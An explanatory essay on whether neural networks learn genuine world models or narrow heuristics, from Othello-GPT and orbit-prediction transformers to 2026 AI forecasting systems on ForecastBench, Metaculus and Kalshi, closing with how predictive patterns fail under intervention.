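In 2024 a group including Karvonen and Rager found that Othello-GPT works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each apply to a few squares in particular circumstances. They didn't find a single general rule for flipping discs. In their later paper on definitions, Li and colleagues accept that the network has both an internal board and a variety of brittle heuristics. Othello-GPT therefore represents the board well, but it relies on many separate rules to work out how moves change it, and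 these usually give the right answer.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves fully determines the board. Forecasters more often have to estimate a state they can't observe, and the best they can do is assign a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do this too.

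One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each step a probability of one third. Suppose she then sees a 0. The first step always produces a 0 and the random step does so half the time, so there is a two-thirds chance that this was the first step and that a 1 comes next. In general, her new belief is

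η′ = η T(x) / P(x),

where η lists her old probabilities, T(x) gives the probability of moving from each step to each other step while emitting x, and P(x) is the overall probability of seeing x.

Much like causal states, these beliefs summarise the past for prediction. Two beliefs can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next digit. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the one after it is a 0. After seeing 10, she gives the next digit the same odds, but the one after it is a 0 only a quarter of the time. A network trained to predict one digit at a time could treat these two situations as the same without predicting the next digit any less accurately.

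Shai and colleagues found that transformers distinguish between situations even when the next prediction is the same. They trained one on a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which share the same next prediction, and fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct probabilities. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in the next prediction explained only 31%. They had to combine the activations from all the layers to find this, probably because the last layer needs only what is relevant to the next token.

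For another process, theory predicts that the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal, and the researchers found the same fractal in the network's activations. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the method does not find the fractal in just any data. This probing evidence shows that the beliefs are present in the activations, but not how the network uses them.

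### Arithmetic and units

Other networks get right answers without the general method a person would expect. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that language models use to do arithmetic. They found many that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the answer. One raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

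Such rules can be precise when combined. Suppose the sum is 47 + 76. If one neuron favours answers between 110 and 130, and another favours answers ending in 3, only 113 and 123 fit both. If a third favours multiples of 3, only 123, the correct answer, fits all three. This process does not involve carrying digits from one column to the next, the method children learn at school.

A 2026 study found a similar method in newer models. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. The sign of

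log(r₁/r₂) + log(s₁/s₂)

then gives the answer, where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units. Here it is 1.96 − 2, or −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models were usually right when the two quantities were very different and much less accurate when they were close. For lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences. The exact difference in length explained only 2%. That figure was bound to be low because the lengths in these questions are all nearly equal, but their similarity doesn't explain why the crude cues predict the model's preferences so well.

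Sasaki and colleagues then edited the models' activations. Changing the parts that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units steered the answers more reliably than changing the parts that represent the two converted lengths. Editing the converted lengths still worked better than chance, so the models seem to contain something like the exact method but rely on it less. The models had to answer immediately. The study didn't test models that write out their reasoning, which could convert the units first.

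### A street map with impossible streets

A network that has learned only partial rules can also appear to have learned a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. A network could nearly always give a valid route between pairs of places that were not paired in its training data. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the network's directions. It had hundreds of streets that don't exist, including some that ran in physically impossible directions and some that would have to pass over other streets.

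A sharper test compares two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. The possible ways to continue are identical, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after either route. A network trained on random routes passed 100% of the time when the test covered only the next turn, but only 50% of the time when the test covered longer continuations.

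The faults show up when a driver has to leave the planned route. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from one network fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The network trained on random routes did much better, presumably because its training data included drivers in unusual places. The researchers also ran a similar test in Othello, replacing a network's move with another legal one. Othello-GPT continued almost perfectly, but a version trained on games between championship players failed at once. Such games, like taxi drivers' routes, contain few examples of what to do after an odd move.

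### Accurate orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers have predicted them in two different ways. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Later in the century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to say where a planet will be. Newton's law also applies to falling apples, tides and spacecraft.

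In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens), each with up to ten planets. The network received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and had to predict the next positions.

Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

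The researchers then tested transfer. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

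F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may not have been able to work out that mass, and hence the full force, from positions alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the distance to change within a system. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a method that started from the right state.

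The researchers repeated the transfer test on Othello. Networks whose moves were legal more than 99% of the time were poor at learning new tasks that depended on the board. These networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the whole board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This fits the training task, because a transformer can use the whole list of moves at every turn to work out as much of the board as the next move requires, without maintaining a complete board.

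The Othello result is weaker than it first appears. Vafa and colleagues gave networks two scores from 0 to 1, one for giving the same answer for the same board and one for giving different answers for different boards. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, and an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. These scores suggest that training taught the transformer nothing useful about boards, but it had learned something reusable that they didn't capture. When both networks had to learn which player had more discs, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

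Large language models also did badly on a small version of the orbit test. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, along with the force at ten of them. The prompt called the force only an "outcome" and asked the models to predict it at the remaining times. In the sample prompt, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a point where the squared distance from the sun is 728. Someone who recognized the outcome as gravity could calculate that it must be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the last point, where the squared distance is 657. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of their predictions were poor and none of the formulas behind them was correct. The test covered only five solar systems. It also required hundreds of calculations, so some of the errors may have been arithmetic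 mistakes. All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe of these codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances this badly can hardly compute a force that depends on distance. In smaller experiments, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

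They therefore gave their own networks exact coordinates. But small errors built up as each prediction became the input for the next, and the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted orbits better than networks with bins.

The networks still didn't learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues changed how much of the past each one could use. They gave one network the last 100 positions and another only the last two. Linear probes could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from the two-position network, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the 100-position network. The probes read the size and shape of the ellipse better from the 100-position network, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the two-position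 network.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²,

where Δt is the time between positions. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and let Δt be 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

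Kepler's method uses the whole path. An ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos(φ − θ)),

where r is the planet's distance and φ its direction from the sun. Three constants describe the orbit: a for its size, e for how elongated it is, and θ for the direction of the planet's closest approach. The ellipse is a compressed regularity, since it replaces a hundred positions with three numbers and leaves out the force that produces them. Adding a rule for how fast the planet moves along the ellipse gives a small world model, but one that works only for an undisturbed planet.

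The 100-position network predicted more accurately. Fitting a curve to many positions averages out small errors, while Newton's method magnifies them. Its formula doubles any error in the current position, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 in the next one. Training a network only to predict undisturbed orbits therefore favors learning the ellipse, and the network's failure to learn Newton's law doesn't show that it couldn't have.

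The ellipse becomes a worse guide if something, such as a collision, knocks the planet off course. Newton's method needs only two positions after the collision to start predicting the new orbit, when most of the last 100 positions still belong to the old one. Liu and colleagues expect a network that computes forces to do better in unfamiliar conditions like these, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

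Liu and colleagues' evidence has other gaps. Probing doesn't show that the two-position network uses the force it represents, and the researchers didn't repeat the transfer test that the earlier network had failed. All their simulated suns had the same mass, while Vafa and colleagues varied theirs. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls, so a network would need at least three on the original data.

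### Cells and human choices

Many people have taken the orbit result as a warning about AI in science. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets well using circles moving on circles around the Earth. The comparison fits Vafa's network better than Liu's, because planets do follow ellipses.

The evidence is mixed for systems whose true laws are unknown. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, report that researchers have found features inside ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, that correspond to known biological structures such as binding sites. Networks trained on gene activity in single cells have done worse. Their internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others, and they haven't beaten simple baselines at predicting the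 effects of interventions such as altering a gene.

Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, is closer to forecasting markets and elections. It predicts the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models do. But Serre and Pavlick cite a critique showing that it sometimes stays accurate without any information about the task. In those cases, it must be relying on patterns in the person's earlier choices. A forecaster may need only those patterns while the task stays the same, but can't use them to predict how people would respond if the experimenter changed the rewards.

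### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally looked ahead through millions of possible moves. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

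Very few of the positions that came up in play were in the chess network's training data, so it could not have simply recalled the answers. It had learned to judge positions well enough to replace most of the search, as chess masters seem to do when they play quickly. However, Stockfish had searched ahead to produce that data, so the network still relied on search done before the game. The network also received the full board at every move, so it never had to work out the position from a list of moves.

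Its rating against other programs was lower, at about 2,300. Because it received only the current position, it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which lets the opponent claim a draw. It also sometimes failed to finish off a won game, because its scores did not separate a move that made progress from others that also looked certain to win. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among those moves.

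The network may also look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network from another strong program, Leela Chess Zero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. When they edited the activations for the square where that later move would end, the network became much worse at choosing its current move. Leela's network can therefore look at least a short way ahead without a separate search program.

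## AI systems that forecast world events

In 2026, systems built around language models forecast world events, such as whether a government will fall by December, about as accurately as the best human forecasters. A chess network receives the whole board at every move, but these systems must first find out what is going on, and no one can give them the rules that events follow. Their makers publish at least an outline of how the systems work, which helps to show how much of the world a forecaster has to represent.

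### From a question to a probability

Most of these systems consist of a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, and a program that makes it do research before it answers. The system from Cassi AI, which led one of the main rankings in July 2026, is typical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), Cassi's system first generates sub-questions and search queries. It then retrieves recent information and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

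Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, runs simpler bots to compare language models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes their prompt. The model receives a summary of the news and writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. Superforecasters do much the same when they start from a base rate and adjust it.

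Some makers then correct a bot's habitual over- or underconfidence with

new log odds = a × old log odds + b,

where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the maker fits a and b to past forecasts. With b = 0 this is the formula the Good Judgment Project used to push its averages away from 50%. When Metaculus applied the correction to bots' forecasts on yes/no questions, their Brier scores fell by 0.016 on average.

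In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasoning was that someone would have to overcome more than 200 different viruses, get a product through trials in time and persuade people to use it for a mild illness, and officials would also have to measure the fall. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

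If each of the four conditions had about an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the explanation gives no probability for any of them, so it doesn't show how the system arrived at 7%. The agreement between the three forecasts is also only weak evidence that they are right, because all three could share the same mistake.

### Where the accuracy comes from

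None of the published designs has a stage that simulates individual voters, ministers or traders. A language model could still represent them implicitly, since its training text includes a great deal about how they behave. Researchers looked for a model of this kind in Othello-GPT's activations, but so far they have tested the forecasting systems only by their inputs and outputs.

Ablations, which remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs, suggest that current information matters most. In a live test, the AIA Forecaster system's Brier score became 3.6 times as high when its developers turned off search. It had scored about 0.10 on 64 live questions, so without search it would score about 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Presumably the model made confident forecasts from outdated information. In Metaculus's tests, the choice of search provider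 made no clear difference.

Longer reasoning helps too. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions that differed in how much they reasoned before answering, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen once in 256 times, but the pairs aren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions.

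Metaculus also surveyed 39 bot makers after its fall 2025 tournament. Of the 15 most successful, 40% had their bots calculate base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the less successful half of the prizewinners. A third of those 15, and none of the others, had their bots look up how similar questions had turned out. These are correlations from a small survey, and makers who use these methods may also do other things better.

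The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement only because the analysis would take too long. An AI system has time to find a historical base rate for almost every part of a question. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. To answer another, about where the Pope would travel, it followed Vatican newsletters to find out his schedule. It didn't need a model of how he decides where to go.

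The evidence favours a forecaster that combines base rates with recent facts and one or two short scenarios. That evidence is incomplete, because a model's written reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer, and developers withhold many details about their systems.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Tests on past events can easily overstate a forecaster's accuracy, because the answers may have leaked into the training data or the search results. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman accuracy for their AI forecaster on 177 questions that had already been resolved, but the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Live tests, in which nobody yet knows the answer, avoid this problem.

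ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, is a live test with 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series, such as whether the number of riots in the Philippines, over a 30-day period starting about two months later, will exceed the 30-day average for the past year. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. These include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

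In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty because the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had answered no questions in common. A perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance between the two and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and were projected to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity in the same month.

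In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested each system against the hypothesis of equal accuracy and could not reject it for Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the forecasters were equally accurate. A high value means the data can't distinguish them, which can also happen when there isn't much data. The institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

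Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is sound. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions once, working largely alone and with little updating. In the Good Judgment Project's own experiments, teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench therefore compares the newest AI systems with people who were working below their best, and its adjustment for difficulty has to account for two years of different questions.

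The human sample is also small on the questions that matter most. Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on 57 market questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The other half depends on 521 questions from data series, which suit a machine that can look up many numbers quickly.

Published scores from different dates can mislead as well. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8, on an index equal to

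100 × (1 − √Brier score).

By August the superforecasters had an index of 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' index had fallen even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because it includes the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, which had risen. This doesn't affect who is ahead on a given day, but someone comparing the April and August figures could wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had got worse.

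### Questions that come with a price

For each market question, forecasters on the main ForecastBench ranking see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they can score well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

ForecastBench runs its own test models both with and without the price, and Dominus compared the results. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 scored by always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on the whole the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. The models had no access to search, however, so these results are weak evidence about a system like Cassi's.

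Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market. The price was reliably more accurate than 442 of them, and none was reliably more accurate than the price after a correction for the number of tests. He describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", but his test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one they were handed and harder to beat. Of the 273 ranked entries, 204 did no better than a forecaster that copied the older price.

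Two forecasters came close to passing the stricter test. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 lower than the market's, and Cassi's system scored 0.022 lower. If each forecaster is judged on its own, its lead would be unlikely to come from luck (p = 0.017 for the superforecasters and p = 0.004 for Cassi's system). Dominus thinks it fair to judge them this way because other people had already singled out both. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it came top on much the same questions, and the best of several hundred entries will usually have had some luck.

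The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mention it in their explanations, so it doesn't make the contest between people and machines unfair. It does change what a high score means, because much of the accuracy on these questions comes from the traders who set the price, which summarises what they know. A system can use that summary without modelling any of the traders, as the uninformed traders do in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but somebody still had to do the research behind it.

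*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It reports that the leading language models added almost no information to the market price, and that newer models added no more than older ones. It also reports that the superforecasters, who took part in only one round, added at least ten times as much as the models.

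Good Judgment cites a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market and, according to its explanations, started from market-based trackers. Before a cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the system at times below 90%. This difference changes the Brier score for a single event by only about 0.01, and the Federal Reserve usually sets rates eight times a year, so it could take a long time to establish such a lead.

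### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs comparisons that avoid several of these problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions in the same season. It chooses ten professionals for their forecasting records and gives them three days for each question. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions from the season, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't decide which bots are on the team. It combines each side's answers into a team forecast.

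On a yes/no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. The average was furthest from zero in the second quarter of 2025, at −20. If the professionals gave 60% to the true outcome, this corresponds to 49% from the bots.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
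| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The newest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which appeared in December. The professionals led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points and gives the interval in the table's last row. The data are therefore consistent with a lead of six points for either side.

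Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring. The bots' result also depends on choosing good ones, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

The improvement since 2025 comes partly from better language models and partly from better programs around them. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots came second out of 96 with a single standard prompt. In the spring of 2026, the best of these bots came 18th out of 173. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

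### The Metaculus Cup and the Kalshi profits

On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the size of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang estimates he built the winner in less than 150 hours, and he beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

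A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Astral Codex Ten found that partway through the summer, only two of the people who had finished in the top ten in the spring were there again. One of Preseen's bots had dropped from the top ten to 40th. The scoring also rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at any hour. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer, though one surprise at those odds is hardly evidence that they forecast badly.

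Profits look like a harder test, because a trader has to beat the price to make money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which the Hindustan Times reports is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch's Kalshi account, which began with $100,000, had grown by 6% since June. FutureSearch also told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%.

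Either a small advantage or luck could explain Preseen's 55,000-fold gain, which is almost 16 doublings. A bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of her money each time can expect to reach that gain after about 2,200 successive bets, and an automated system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But if a million people each staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses, about 15 of them would win every time. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes that Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, and those who lost a $35 stake don't get news coverage. A complete list of Preseen's bets, with the price of each, would distinguish between the two explanations, because chance is much less likely to produce a long run of small gains than a few huge wins.

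The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his system had already taken the easy profits and others were now competing for them. Price impact limits profits in the stock market in the same way.

### Is there room above the best people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit. They would therefore expect bots to tie with a team of professionals.

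Forecasts alone don't show how accurately events could be predicted. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance and 70% of them happen. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If half of these events had a 90% chance and the other half 50%, someone with enough information to tell them apart would have an expected score of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Both forecasters would be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that no one could do better.

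Less direct evidence comes from comparing sophisticated forecasts with crude ones. Daniel Reeves, who also expects a plateau, cites a study he published in 2010 with Sharad Goel and others, which is described in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). The study compared prediction markets with simple models. The model for American football used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, and the model for film revenues used the number of screens showing the film and how often people searched for it online. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller for football and 6% smaller for films. If a crowd with money at stake can hardly improve on models with two or three inputs, most of the remaining error may be chance.

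Alexander replies that 3% is a small share of the total error but not a small improvement. Adding the teams' records to home advantage had reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. He also points out that football is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

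Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about even matches by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the typical error was 13.5 points for the simple model and 13.0 for the best market, still a small gap. Alexander isn't convinced, because the professionals' Brier score on Metaculus is 0.13 better than always saying 50%, while the equivalent difference in the football data is 0.04. This shows that questions about politics are more predictable than football games, but it doesn't show that a lot remains to be predicted, because some of the 0.13 comes from questions anyone could answer, such as Alexander's own example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

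He then makes three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could become, on a scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI system 30, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. For the first, he assumes AI will improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models, and gets 56. He bases the second on the lead that Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, has over ordinary superforecasters, and gets 65. The third comes from chess, where the best programs can give a top player a handicap of 2.4 pawns and still win. He rounds this to three pawns, equates it with three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals, and gets 85.

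He illustrates the scores with a hypothetical event that has a 50% probability on a prediction market and later happens. The three forecasters would, on average, give it probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%.

The anchors are weak, as Alexander largely admits. Each takes the size of an advance from somewhere else, and none measures how uncertain world events are. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which he calls "something of an advertisement". A reviewer suggested 40, which would shrink its lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5. Alexander did some of the conversions roughly, with help from an AI. His estimate of about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans is better read as a considered hunch than as a result of the calculation.

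### Telling a plateau from continued gains

The estimates are still useful because they are large enough to test. On the measure that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who says 54% where another says 50% leads by 100 × ln(0.54/0.50), or about 8 points. The other two estimates correspond to leads of about 11 and 22 points, and 22 points is roughly the professionals' lead over the bots in the second quarter of 2025. With a standard error of 3 points, one season would probably be enough to detect a lead of 8 points, and almost certainly enough to detect a lead of 22. Detecting a lead of 2 points would take about ten times as many questions.

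General models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus. If that pace carries over to the team comparison, the bots should be about 11 points ahead by the summer of 2027. Between the spring and summer of 2026 they gained only 1 point, compared with the 3.6 expected from about four months at that pace. But the uncertainty in the difference between two seasons is nearly 4 points, so the smaller gain isn't yet a sign of a plateau.

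If the gap between bots and professionals stayed near zero for several more seasons while language models improved at other tasks, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. It wouldn't settle the matter, because professionals also use AI for research, so both sides could be improving together. Metaculus could help distinguish shared improvement from a limit on prediction by keeping one bot unchanged from year to year, apart from its access to current news. If the professionals and the new bots both pulled further ahead of that bot, forecasts would still have had room to improve. If all three stayed level, a limit would be the more likely explanation.

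Beating current market prices would be another good sign. A system that did so over thousands of questions chosen before anyone knew the results would have found information that the traders had missed. Researchers would have to name the system beforehand, as they could now do with Cassi's, to rule out picking one that had just been lucky.

The Forecasting Research Institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. Most of the evidence so far concerns events a few months away, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest that will extend that range a little. It opens to people and AI systems in early 2027, and its questions will have answers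 by the end of that year.

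## Where learned regularities fail

The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more likely conditions are to change before anyone knows the outcome. Such changes explain why a weather network trained without strong cyclones failed on them, and why taxi directions went wrong after a detour. Sometimes forecasters cause the change themselves, as investors did when their trading on published patterns shrank the profits. A pattern can also fail when someone tries to change an outcome by changing something that predicts it.

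### A warning lamp and a pump

Suppose a factory pump overheats on 30 days out of 100. Each time, a warning lamp comes on and the pump stops an hour later. On the other 70 days the lamp stays dark and the pump keeps running. A forecaster who forecasts a 100% chance of a breakdown when the lamp is on and 0% when it is off can get a perfect Brier score of 0 without knowing anything about heat.

An inspector then tests the lamp by holding it on every morning for 100 days. The forecaster says 100% each time, but the pump stops on only 30 of those days, so her Brier score is 0.70. She would have scored 0.21 by ignoring the lamp and always saying 30%. In the notation for interventions,

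P(pump stops | lamp on) = 1, but P(pump stops | do(lamp on)) = 0.3.

The lamp predicted breakdowns only because overheating caused both. When the inspector controls the lamp, it no longer carries any information about the heat.

A longer record wouldn't have helped her. Another factory could have exactly the same record even if its lamp circuit also contained a relay that switches the pump off. There, the inspector's test would stop the pump every time, and a manager could keep an overheated pump running by cutting the circuit. If he cut it in the first factory, he would have just as many breakdowns and no warning. In both factories' records, the lamp is on exactly when the pump is overheated, so adding more days wouldn't distinguish them. Pressing the test button once on a cool day would show which factory has the relay.

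### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

A pattern can fail under intervention even when it reflects a real causal link, if that link depends on people who adapt. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips used almost a century of data to show that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. The United States seemed to follow a similar pattern between 1961 and 1969, when unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% and inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Some economists concluded that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted a little more inflation.

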